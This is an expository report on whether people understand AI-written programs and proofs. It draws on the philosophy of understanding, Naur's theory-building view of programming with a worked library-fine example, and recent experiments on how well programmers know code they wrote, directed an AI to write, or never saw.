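# Machine-written programs and proofs as evidence of understanding

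## Programs, proofs and what it means to understand one

A machine-written program or proof is one produced mainly by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whoever gave the instruction. Until recently, almost every program and proof had a human author, and people could presume the author understood it. Students sometimes copied proofs from books, and programmers pasted in code they had found elsewhere and left it alone because it worked. But someone had usually worked out the proof or code, and people could ask them about it. AI systems now write much working code and prove major theorems, including a September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A program can therefore run, and a proof can be correct, without anyone being able to say why. This raises questions that belong partly to software engineering and partly to philosophy, which has long studied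 the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why.

### Programs, tests and proofs

The small task of adding up the first n odd numbers is enough to introduce the vocabulary. For n = 3, the answer is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

Source code is the text of a program, written in a language that people can read and a computer can carry out. Code to add up the first n odd numbers might start a total at zero and loop, adding 1, then 3, then 5, until it has added n numbers. A specification describes what a program should do, here "given a whole number n, zero or greater, return the sum of the first n odd numbers". A test checks one case against the specification, for example by running the program with n = 3 and checking that it returns 9. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, and this program has infinitely many possible inputs. A coding agent is an AI system that edits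 files, runs code and corrects its own errors on instruction, so a person can ask for the program in one sentence and receive it with its tests already passing.

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which use prose and symbols and skip whatever a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a logical language with exact rules so that a computer can check it. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are software for writing and checking formal proofs. Formal proofs can also deal with programs. For example, one can prove that the loop above meets its specification for every n, whereas testing would cover a few hundred values. The computer checks whether the conclusion follows, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what the program should do.

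The Curry–Howard correspondence is a result in logic that matches proofs with programs. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use it in *Beyond World Models* to treat a proof as a series of steps that a machine could run. One can then ask, for both proofs and programs, whether following every step amounts to understanding the whole.

### One theorem, two proofs

The sums of the first odd numbers run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and so the sum of the first n of them seems to be n². One proof goes by induction, a method in which one proves a statement for the number 1 and then shows that, if it holds for some n, it holds for the next number too. The statement holds for 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose that the first n odd numbers, the last of which is 2n − 1, add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

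n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

So the statement holds for n + 1, and therefore for every n.

The other proof is a picture. It starts with a single square cell. Three more cells, placed in an L around two of its sides, make a 2-by-2 square, and five more make a 3-by-3 square. Extending an n-by-n square this way always takes n cells along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. The first n odd numbers therefore fill an n-by-n square, so their sum is n².

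Both proofs give certainty, provided that the person looking at the picture has understood the general step and not just the first few Ls, but readers are likely to learn different things from them. The induction starts with the formula n² and confirms it, so a reader can check every line without learning why the sums are squares. Someone who has seen the Ls can explain where the squares come from and work out related sums. The odd numbers from 7 to 11 must fill a 6-by-6 square with a 3-by-3 corner missing, so they add up to 36 − 9 = 27. Starting with a 1-by-2 rectangle instead of a single cell gives the sum of the first n even numbers, n(n + 1). In three dimensions, the successive shells of a cube contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 cells, and their running totals are cubes.

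Understanding happens in the reader, though, and a proof, with or without a picture, only makes it easier or harder. The algebra of the induction step and the count of cells in an L express the same fact, so a reader who notices that the odd numbers are the differences between successive squares can get every one of those extensions without drawing anything. Another reader may admire the drawing and get none of them.

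Some proofs are easy to check but hard to understand. In 1990 the mathematician Don Zagier proved in one sentence that any prime number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is the sum of two squares. The proof starts with all triples of natural numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime p. A cleverly chosen rule pairs these triples off and leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs triples off, and because their number is odd, this second pairing must leave some triple over too. In that triple y equals z, so p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The swap exchanges the first two and leaves the last unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2². According to Gupta and Pruthi, checking the proof takes only elementary facts about sets and pairings, yet many mathematicians who verify it easily still struggle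 to understand it. The proof doesn't explain why it uses that set or that rule. Gupta and Pruthi quote the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and feel that they have not understood while the steps seem "engendered by caprice".

### What philosophers take understanding to be

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding concerns connections and is usually harder to gain. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, used proofs to make the point in a passage quoted in Stephen Grimm's *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019). It is one thing for a schoolchild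 to accept on good authority that certain lines prove a theorem, and "quite another to understand the connection, to see how the elements hang ...". Philosophers widely agree on this much, but disagree about what the seeing consists of.

Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities, above all the ability to draw conclusions in a new case. For example, someone who understands why a heavy brick broke a window can infer that a raindrop would not have broken it, while someone who has only memorised the sentence "the brick broke it" may be unable to make that inference.

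Grimm himself emphasizes what a person grasps more than what the person can do. He argued in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014) that we primarily understand the real relationships by which one thing depends on another, rather than sentences about them. Most of his examples are causal, and nothing causes n² to be the sum of the first n odd numbers, but he allows for wider relations of possibility and necessity, which cover mathematics. Jonathan Kvanvig, another epistemologist, has a similar view, that to understand a subject is to grasp the "explanatory and conceptual connections" among pieces of information about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two views because Kvanvig's connections hold among the contents of a person's beliefs, while Grimm's hold in the world. This difference matters to someone who has to repair a program, because an explanation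 of why the program works can be coherent but false.

Dependence also comes at different levels, and a large part of understanding is finding the right one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime, and Gupta and Pruthi use it to show how an accurate answer can miss the point. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. An accurate answer is that its neighbours never fell, nor did theirs, and so on back to the start. The useful answer is that 641 is prime and the domino falls only when the machine finds a divisor. A programmer who steps through code and can report what each line did may likewise miss why the program behaves as it does.

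Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, treats understanding as skill with a theory. He and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules sees at once that heating it in a closed vessel will raise the pressure, since faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. Experienced programmers do something similar when they predict, before anyone runs the code, what a proposed change will break.

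These accounts bear on whether one person can give another understanding by telling, which matters when an AI system can produce an explanation for every program it writes. Linda Zagzebski holds that testimony cannot pass on understanding. Hills thinks it can rarely do so, just as hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook. De Regt's view also suggests that this is hard, since skill comes with practice. On Kvanvig's view, a speaker can supply all the information and even state the connections, but the listener has to grasp them.

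Grimm disagrees. While waiting for a train at Paddington Station in London, he came to understand why it was late when a loudspeaker announcement said that a passenger had fallen ill. Similarly, someone who asks why a dish is so spicy can learn why by being told that it has jalapeños in it. People often pass on understanding this way. He suggests that whether they succeed depends on how much work the recipient has to do. You can give someone a corkscrew by handing it to them, but you haven't really given them a phone if you hand them a box of its several hundred parts.

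Grimm is right about the train, but in his easy cases the listener already knows about trains, passengers and illness, and lacks only a single link. A person who asks an AI system to explain ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code may get only true sentences in reply and still not see how they fit together. Understanding can pass by testimony on Grimm's account, while on the others it cannot, or only with difficulty. For large programs and long proofs, both sides still lead to much the same practical advice, which is that the recipient has to work out how the pieces fit together.

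### Four tests

We can't look into people's heads to see whether they have grasped a connection, so we judge by their performance. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that this is how the concept of understanding works, not just a practical substitute. A mental model, a person's internal picture of how something works, may well make the performance possible. But we call the model correct because the person gets things right, not the other way round. Ylikoski says people can show that they understand a thing by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. Handling new cases, which comes from Hills, is a fourth test. The odd numbers can illustrate all four. Suppose a coding agent has replaced the loop described earlier with a single instruction, "multiply n by n".

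- **Explain.** Why does the multiplication give the right answer? The nested Ls would do as a reply, and so would the gaps between squares. "The tests pass" would not.
- **Predict.** What happens if someone enters −3? The loop never starts, so the old program returns 0, while the new one returns 9. The two agree wherever the specification applies and part company outside it.
- **Modify.** A new requirement comes in: leave out the first k odd numbers. Someone who understands the program subtracts k².
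- **Transfer.** Can the person carry the idea to a different problem, such as the even numbers or the cubes?

In this report, understanding a program or proof means grasping why the program works or why the proof holds. A person shows this understanding by explaining the program or proof, making predictions about it, modifying it and applying its ideas elsewhere. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur used the word "theory" for the knowledge that lets a programmer do these things with a program.

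People can pass any one of these tests without understanding, for example by memorising an explanation or by running a program to "predict" its output. Ylikoski notes that some people also fail to explain a thing they handle expertly, because they cannot put what they know into words. For mathematics, the logician Jeremy Avigad lists more specific abilities, such as telling the key steps of a proof from the routine ones, saying why a step was natural to try, and outlining the whole proof. Testing for these mostly means asking for a better explanation. Understanding comes in degrees on all of these measures. People understand a program or proof better when they can answer more varied questions about it and repair more kinds of failure.

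### The illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people whether they understand would be quicker, but their answers are weak evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. If 90% of people who understood a program felt that they understood it, and 80% of people who did not understand it felt the same way, the ratio would be 90 to 80, and the feeling would provide almost no evidence of understanding. These figures are invented, but psychologists have studied how much people's feeling of understanding differs from their actual understanding.

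Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then at Yale, published the best-known experiments in 2002. They first taught people to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, showing them what explanations of a crossbow would look like at levels 1, 4 and 7. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated their understanding again. They gave further ratings after a diagnostic question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and after an expert's explanation.

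In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman recalled that people's average rating began near the middle of the scale. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain, and many were shocked at how little they had been able to write. Later researchers calculated the size of the drop from two of the original studies. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) gives it as d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. This is a moderate change in how well people believed they understood, so it does not directly measure how little they understood.

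General overconfidence doesn't explain the result well, because ratings fell little or not at all when the topic was a fact such as a national capital, the plot of a film, or a procedure such as cooking pasta. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, discusses another possible explanation, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average on a second measurement. But regression wouldn't be expected to lower an average that starts near the middle of the scale. When she brought participants back after a week, explaining lowered their ratings again, and by more than the first time.

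People may also have misunderstood what they were rating. When asked how well they know how a phone works, they may instead answer the easier question of how well they can use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* attributes part of the overconfidence to this confusion. If so, the early ratings were partly correct answers to a different question. The confusion still matters for programs, because someone who can operate a program is especially likely to make the same substitution when asked whether they understand it.

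Keil's list of causes, which Ylikoski sets out, seems to fit programmers well. People mistake information they can read off an object in front of them for knowledge they already have. They understand what a part is for and assume that they also know how it works. They seldom have to explain anything, so they get little feedback on how well they would do, and they cannot easily test themselves because they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation looks like. Expertise does not prevent the mistake either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of training, but not everyday topics. One of their examples of a topic from a field of training is object-oriented programming, a common way of organising code. People also feel that they understand more when they believe that somebody else does. In experiments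 that Wilson describes, participants rated their understanding of invented phenomena higher after reading that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to get hold of. Someone working with a coding agent is in roughly that situation, although the experiments did not involve one.

Having to write out an explanation reliably weakens the illusion. Thinking hard about whether one could explain something also lowers the ratings, but by less. This is a reason to prefer the four tests to anyone's assurance that they understand, including one's own.

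The tests can be applied to more than one party, and three questions about a machine-written work are easily confused: whether the person who commissioned it understands it, whether the machine does, and whether anyone needs to. The person may have supplied the central idea or only the instruction that started the agent, and the finished text looks the same either way. Either the person or the machine could understand the work without the other doing so. Whether anyone needs to understand it hardly matters for "multiply n by n", because anyone who wants to know why it works can find out in a minute with squared paper. It does matter for software that calculates drug doses in a hospital, because the dosing rules will change one day, and whoever updates the program will have to know what else depends on the line they are about to edit.

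## Naur's argument that a program lives in its programmers' minds

Whoever updates the hospital's dosing program will need to know things that aren't in its text. Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that this kind of knowledge is the main thing programmers produce and that the program text is secondary. He was opposing what he took to be the more common view, that programming means producing a program and some documents to go with it. The essay began as a keynote address to the Euromicro conference in August 1984.

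That view has lasted. *What Is Programming?*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a survey of 81 people involved in teaching introductory programming in Danish higher education, about two-thirds of them course assistants. When the researchers sorted the answers by keyword, 35% defined programming in terms of writing code or instructions and 36% in terms of solving problems.

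Naur's argument has four premises:

1. Programs have to change, because the activities in the world that they serve keep changing.
2. Changing a program well takes knowledge that its programmers have and its documents do not supply.
3. This knowledge is a theory in the sense of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, which means that it lets people explain and justify what they do as well as do it.
4. Nobody can write such a theory down in full, because using it depends on recognising similarities that no rule captures.

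Naur concludes that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of the program, and that the program loses an essential part of itself once the people who hold that theory are gone.

Hardly anyone disputes that useful programs have to change. Naur adds that using a program gives people ideas for further things it ought to do. He also argues that changing a program can be expensive even though its text is easy to edit, because typing isn't the main cost. Buildings can be expensive to change too, and their owners often find it cheaper to demolish and rebuild than to alter them. Programmers can't avoid the problem by building in flexibility beforehand, since they have to design, test and describe each option without knowing whether anyone will need it. But the argument applies only to programs that have to change. Naur gives no reason why anyone should have a theory of a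 script that is run once to rename photographs and never changed.

### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur gives two cases as evidence that programmers know more than their documents record. In one, a team he calls group A had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can carry out. It worked very well. Group B wanted to write a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Under their contract, group B received the annotated program text, full documentation, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

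Group B sent its design proposals to group A for review. In several major cases the proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. They relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With their help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took it over without that help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

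The other case is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer adapted every copy to the customer's sensors and displays. Its installation and fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who looked after particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

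These are anecdotes that Naur either lived through or heard from people who had. He gives no names or dates and does not say how many of group B's proposals were good. The compiler case is strong evidence that group B, with the documents it had, lacked something that group A had. It is much weaker evidence that no documents could have supplied it, because group B might well have made the same proposals if the documentation had buried the important parts or if its members had been short of time. *Holding A Theory*, a critical essay on Naur, offers a roughly similar reading, in which both groups had the same information but group B did not know which parts mattered. The essay suggests that if a compiler offers a simple way to add a feature, somebody ought to be able to write a document that leads the reader to it.

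Neither of Naur's two cases was a controlled experiment. Yet he dismisses published reports of success with programming methods because nobody had tested the methods in controlled experiments. He uses "programming methods" to mean sets of rules about what programmers should do and in what order.

### What Ryle meant by a theory

Ryle taught philosophy at Oxford and is best known for *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes his comparison of speakers of a language to a villager who walks to church every week without thinking about the route. Drawing a map of the route would be a different task for the villager. In the same way, people use words correctly without being able to state the rules for using them.

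Naur takes two ideas from Ryle. The first is that acting intelligently is not a matter of following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so if following it well required another rule, that rule would need a third, and so on without end. Someone acting intelligently does the thing well, notices and corrects lapses, and learns from others' examples. The second idea is that people have a theory of what they are doing if they can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. The theory need not be grand or scientific, and someone planning where to put the furniture may have one. Having a theory also takes more than knowing general principles. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but also sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognise other cases like them.

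A program's theory is knowledge of how the program handles some part of the world. Suppose a library lends books for 14 days and uses a program to list the overdue ones. A programmer who has the theory can say what each part of the program stands for in the library, and what the program leaves out, such as whether anybody reads the books. She can explain why it stores the date of each loan instead of the due date (the librarians sometimes change the loan period). When the librarians ask for something new, she can see which existing part of the program the request resembles. In Naur's view, her knowledge goes beyond the documentation in all three respects.

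Naur thinks nobody can reduce the last of these abilities to rules. The resemblance holds between things in the world, and people recognise it as they recognise faces, tunes and the taste of wines, without being able to list the criteria. In *Dave's Paper Notes*, a programmer's online notes on the essay, Dave calls the claim that a theory cannot be written down the essay's most contentious point. He defends it by comparison with a board game, where the rule book can describe strategies but reading it doesn't replace playing against experienced players. Jimmy Miller also defends the claim, though he finds Naur's defence indirect and too reliant on readers knowing Ryle's work.

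Naur's argument has a gap, because a document can convey a resemblance by example even if no list of criteria captures it. A team could write up twenty past changes to its program, including the designs it rejected, and a newcomer who studied them might learn to see what fits, much as people learn to recognise a composer by listening to recordings. Naur partly concedes this when he says that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on knowing model solutions to typical problems.

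For Ryle, someone who has a theory can state it, in speech or in writing, and an intelligent pupil can learn it from lessons. He denied only that stating a theory is all there is to having one. This supports the view that a person who can merely recite the documentation lacks the theory, but not Naur's much stronger claim that the theory "could not conceivably be expressed".

### Closure days at the library

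Naur says programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct", some of which fit the program's theory while others are mere patches. He gives no worked example, but the library can supply one.

The program has a function called *days_out*, a named piece of code that other parts of the program can use. It takes the date of a loan and returns the number of days since then. The overdue report lists every loan for which *days_out* is more than 14. The librarians now ask that days when the library is closed no longer count, since nobody can return a book on those days.

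One programmer edits the report so that it subtracts any closure days from the number *days_out* returns before comparing the result with 14. Another programmer leaves the report unchanged and edits *days_out* to skip closure days. Suppose a book is borrowed on 1 March and the library closes that month only from 8 to 12 March. On 20 March the book has been out for 19 days, 5 of which don't count, so both versions compute 14 and leave it off the report. On 21 March both compute 15 and list it. As long as only the report uses *days_out*, no test of the report can distinguish the two versions.

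A year later the library introduces a fine of 20 pence for each day a book is late. Whoever adds it to the program calculates it the obvious way, by subtracting 14 from *days_out* and multiplying the result by 20 pence.

| | 20 March: on the report? | 20 March: fine | 21 March: on the report? | 21 March: fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched report | No | £1.00 | Yes | £1.20 |
| Changed *days_out* | No | None | Yes | £0.20 |

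The patched program charges a pound for a book that isn't overdue. Someone can repair this by subtracting closure days in the fine calculation as well, but the rule then exists in two places. When the library opens a second branch with different closing days, whoever updates the program has to find both. A program repaired like this for ten years may end up like the compiler.

Always changing the shared function would not work either. Suppose the later request had come from the library's insurer, which covers rare books for up to 30 days outside the building. The insurer counts every day, because a thief can steal a book from a borrower's house even when the library is closed. In this case, the patched program gives the right number and the other one gives too few days. To choose well, the programmer has to know whether the library is counting the days on which a borrower could have returned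 the book or the days the book spends outside the building. This is a fact about libraries, as Naur would expect. A programmer who saw the distinction would probably write two functions and name each after the days it counts.

The next programmer could learn most of what she needed from those names. The example supports Naur's view that a program can produce the right output after a change that doesn't fit it, but it also shows that a document (here, two well-chosen names) can record part of the theory. This program is tiny, though. In 200,000 lines there may be thousands of such reasons, and a reader who finds them all written down still has to work out which ones matter for the current request.

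### Program life, death and revival

For Naur, a program is alive while a team that has the program's theory controls it, and in particular every change to it. The program dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running for years and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory.

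A living program can outlast its first programmers if they pass the theory on. Naur thinks newcomers cannot learn it just by reading the program and its documents. They need to work closely with people who already have it, watching how they handle odd behaviour and requests for changes, and discussing how the program relates to the world. He compares this to learning a musical instrument, which pupils do mainly by playing under supervision. He concludes that managers should stop treating programmers as replaceable parts and give them permanent positions, with a status like that of engineers or lawyers. He leaves open how far theory building can be taught.

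Naur considers the program text a secondary product, and he does not say that typing it creates the theory. He also thinks newcomers can acquire the theory from colleagues, so people who did not write a program can have its theory. In the monitoring case, he credits the fault-finders with years of close involvement but does not say that they wrote the system.

Naur's account of revival is harder to interpret. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory merely from its documentation, but then advises teams to attempt revival only in exceptional situations, because it is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original. The two statements are consistent if a new team can never be sure of recovering the same theory from documents alone but can, with effort, build some theory that fits the program. Naur also remarks that new teams nearly always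 have some knowledge of the old team's theory, so they seldom depend on documentation alone. On this reading, the impossibility matters less than it first appears to, because new programmers who can explain the program, justify its parts and change it well have a theory of it by Naur's own criteria, whether or not it matches the first team's.

Naur would prefer the new team to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more than reviving the old program, and possibly less. He reasons that programmers who try to build a theory around somebody else's text feel torn between the text and their own ideas. He gives no figures, and his claim about cost is hard to accept without them for a system of 200,000 lines.

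*Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) describes how researchers got two old systems running again, with an AI coding assistant doing much of the work. Both systems were attempts to model how people program. One was Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961, and the other was KBEmacs, built at MIT in the 1980s. The recovered programs reproduce Simon's published examples and a sequence that KBEmacs produced in 1984. But a dead program can still run, so matching the old output does not amount to revival in Naur's sense. A better test would be to extend KBEmacs and ask its makers whether the extension fits. The researchers can at least say what idea of programming each system embodies. Simon treated programming as a search for steps that reduce the distance to a goal, and the MIT group treated it as recognising familiar patterns and combining them. Knowing this is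 part of having a theory of the programs, and the researchers presumably got much of it from documents.

### How much documents can carry

In *A Study of Documentation for Software Architecture*, Ernst and Robillard (2023) tested what newcomers learn from documents. They gave 65 students at two Canadian universities 75 minutes to read about JetUML, a diagram editor of about 10,000 lines that Robillard had developed, and answer questions on it. The students received a description of the program's architecture, or large-scale structure, in 800 to 1,000 words, written either as a structured reference document or as an essay with the same content. The questions ranged from what one layer of the program is responsible for to how the student would add a new type of diagram or a status bar. The students could also consult the source code or anything else they liked.

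The researchers found no significant effect of format overall, although their estimates for the two design questions favour the essay. Having seen the source code before the experiment made more difference. In their model, students who were new to the code had a nearly 40% chance of the lowest score, compared with 12% for those who knew it. Acceptable answers also drew on the source code more often for the design questions (23 out of 65) than for those about the layer's responsibilities (4 out of 37).

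Naur would expect a thousand words on architecture to be inadequate for people who have to design something. But he also counts the program text among the materials that cannot convey the theory, and in this study the students who had read some of it did better. The result doesn't refute him, because the students who knew the code were mostly at McGill University, where Robillard works and undergraduate classes use JetUML. Some of them may have learned about the program from the person who had its theory, as Naur recommends. Robillard also marked the answers. Ernst and Robillard compared two short formats, so they did not test a long document that explains the reasons behind a design.

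*III. The Scope of Naur's Pessimism* proposes that Naur's doubts apply only to technical documents, such as code and specifications, and leave room for other kinds of writing. This position is sensible but reads Naur generously. Group B had plenty of written discussion of the design, and if nobody could conceivably express something, an essay couldn't express it either.

Other critics question whether a program's theory exists only in people's minds. *Holding A Theory* describes the theory as distributed across people, organisations, source files, documentation and running systems. Barn and Clark argue that one program may have several theories, and that people must be able to state these independently of the program. Naur writes as though a team shared a single theory, but he also discusses a commercial system with 500 programmers, and it is hard to believe that every one of them could explain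 the whole system. The theory of a large program probably consists of many partial theories, together with some knowledge of whom to ask.

Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, disagrees with Naur and places the theory in the code. A coding agent does not store what it learns during a session in the underlying model, so anything worth keeping has to go into files. In one of his examples, a simplified radiotherapy program calculates the dose of radiation at a given depth in water. One line holds the measured output of a particular treatment machine. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more, so a computer can check this knowledge even if everybody has forgotten it. The library could similarly test that a closed day adds nothing to a fine.

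Monperrus concedes that a computer cannot execute the reasons behind a choice. Programmers can put them in comments, the notes in source code that the computer ignores, but then no test checks them. If the library reverses its policy on closure days and a programmer updates the function and its tests but forgets the comment above it, every test still passes, though the comment is now false. Much of what Naur cares about is why each part of a program is as it is, and tests don't check that. Both men appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who distinguished the contents of thought from physical objects and from anyone's state of mind. Popper's idea of "knowledge without a knower" suits Monperrus better than Naur, who calls the theory a mental possession of each programmer.

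Naur seems to be right that people have to build the theory of a program for themselves, but too sure that documents can't give them enough to build it from. In his two cases, people learned much faster from colleagues than from documents. The difference depends on the program and the documents, and he had no measurements of either.

### When a machine writes the program

Naur treated building a program and building its theory as the same activity. This was reasonable in 1985, when a team could hardly finish a program without working out how it would do its job. He did not consider a program written without anyone forming a theory of it. Work on programming with AI now draws on him. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), for example, uses his point that source code does not capture why a program is structured as it is. The natural extension of his argument is that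 nobody holds the theory of a machine-written program when it is created, so the program is, in his terms, already dead when it first runs.

The extension needs a premise that Naur does not supply: that nobody, including the agent, acquires the theory while the agent writes the program. Naur would have said the agent could not acquire it, because he held that only human beings have theories. But his argument shows at most that stated rules cannot capture a theory, and an AI system that learns from examples need not work by stated rules. This leaves open whether agents do hold theories. Either way, an agent that keeps nothing between sessions is in the position of a new team that has the files but no colleagues, and Naur would expect such a team to produce patches. *Holding A Theory* compares language models with group B for this reason, though its author also finds them unusually good at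 following the traces of a theory that a codebase contains.

The premise must also hold for the person who directs the agent, and it is surely true of some such people and false of others. A librarian who types "stop counting closure days" and accepts the result once the tests pass has learned nothing about *days_out*. A programmer might ask the agent to show her everything that uses the function, reject a patch to the report, and settle with the librarians which days should count and why. She has then done much of what Naur calls theory building without typing any code. Naur did not equate building a theory with typing, so he gives no reason to deny that she has the theory, or to think that she has learned as much as she would have by writing the code herself. Only experiments can settle how much she has learned by comparison.

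## Whether writing code teaches what directing a machine does not

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether people learn less about a program when they direct an AI system than when they write the code themselves. They gave people short programming tasks, let them use an AI system for some of the work, and then questioned them about the code. In the larger experiments, people knew less about code they had written with AI. They remembered less of its wording and understood less of how it worked, but only parts of the experiments separate the two effects.

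### How writing might teach

The generation effect is people's tendency to remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described it in 1978. In their experiments, people either read pairs of words such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" with the letter f and had to think of the synonym. They remembered the words they had thought of better than the words they had read. In 2007, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined the results of 86 studies and found a moderate average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations.

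The effect probably applies to code, but it is an effect on memory. A programmer who invents the name *days_out* is likely to remember it, which will help her find her way around the library program. But she could remember the name perfectly without knowing whether the function should skip closure days. People who direct an agent write the instructions themselves, so they may remember what they asked for better than what the agent produced.

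Self-explanation, which means explaining material to oneself while studying it, comes closer to understanding. A student might say why each step follows from the one before, for instance. Michelene Chi and colleagues reported in 1994 that pupils who explained a text about the circulation of the blood to themselves, line by line, learned more from it than pupils who read it twice. A person can do the same with an agent's code as she reads it. But writing code makes self-explanation harder to avoid, because a programmer has to know what the next line must do before she can write it, while a reader can skip it.

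Programmers also learn from their errors. When a program fails, its author often believed something false about it, and she has to find out what before she can go on. Coding agents run the code and correct their own errors, so the person directing one may never see most failures.

Psychologists call physical actions that reduce the mental work of a task, such as putting an appointment in a calendar, "cognitive offloading". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises three experiments on it by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. Offloading improved people's performance on the task but worsened it on a later, unexpected memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, the loss nearly disappeared, even though they still had to offload. It seems people can use the attention they save to learn the material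 if they have a reason to.

All of this suggests that writing code should teach more than accepting finished code, but what a person loses by accepting it depends on which part of the work she skipped. Someone who produced none of the code is likely to forget its wording, and someone who met no errors is likely to be worse at finding them. Someone who missed explaining the code to herself could make up for it by studying the code afterwards.

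### Code that people wrote, directed or had never seen

Oertel and colleagues compared all three cases using results from 35 people who could program in Java, including students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small tasks each needed a single function: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one function without AI, produced another with the help of an AI chat system, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which way of working. Because everyone worked in all three conditions, this crossover design largely cancels out differences in ability between people.

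The participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorise anything. Their functions had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted four faults in each function, for example by changing a number by one or a plus to a minus. The experimenter also planted five faults in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. The participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it or looking anything up.

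| Code | Planted faults found | Modelled time per fault | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Machine-assisted | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

The modelled times adjust for differences between tasks and between people. Each fault in unseen code took 2.68 times as long as one in self-written code (one sentence in the paper reverses this). The difference between self-written and machine-assisted code is less certain. If writing and directing taught equally well, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 4% of such experiments (p = 0.043). The corresponding figure for the difference between machine-assisted and unseen code is below 0.1%.

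People who directed the machine therefore knew the code less well than if they had written it, but much better than if they had never seen it. They took 54.7 seconds longer per fault in unseen code than in code they had written, and directing the machine removed 45.6 of those seconds, or 83%. It also closed 61% of the gap in the share of faults found. While directing, the participants had described the problem, judged the replies and fitted the code into a project, and they sometimes had to repair it. The model, Qwen3-32B, failed the grade task on its first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials.

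The comparison with unseen code favors directing a machine, though. Participants spent an average of 14 and a half minutes producing the machine-assisted function, but they had never tried to solve the problem behind the unseen one. Some of their advantage on the machine-assisted function probably came from having looked at the code before. A fairer comparison would give people the same amount of time to study a finished function. The experiment didn't include this, so it doesn't show that people learned from giving the instructions.

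On tasks this small, using AI saved far more time than it added. It cut the average programming time by about ten minutes, from 24:41 to 14:31, and added half a minute to the search for faults. Oertel and colleagues call the shortfall cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it for their work, and consider it small here and quickly closed. But participants also missed 20% of the faults in machine-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a fault that nobody notices can waste much more than half a minute.

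### Remembering code and understanding it

People can sometimes find a planted fault without understanding the code. A programmer who wrote "less than or equal to" and now sees "less than" may mark the line just because it looks different. Oertel and colleagues therefore asked participants, for each fault they had marked, whether they had remembered the original code. Participants said they had for 59.3% of the faults they found in code they had written themselves and 34.3% of those in machine-assisted code.

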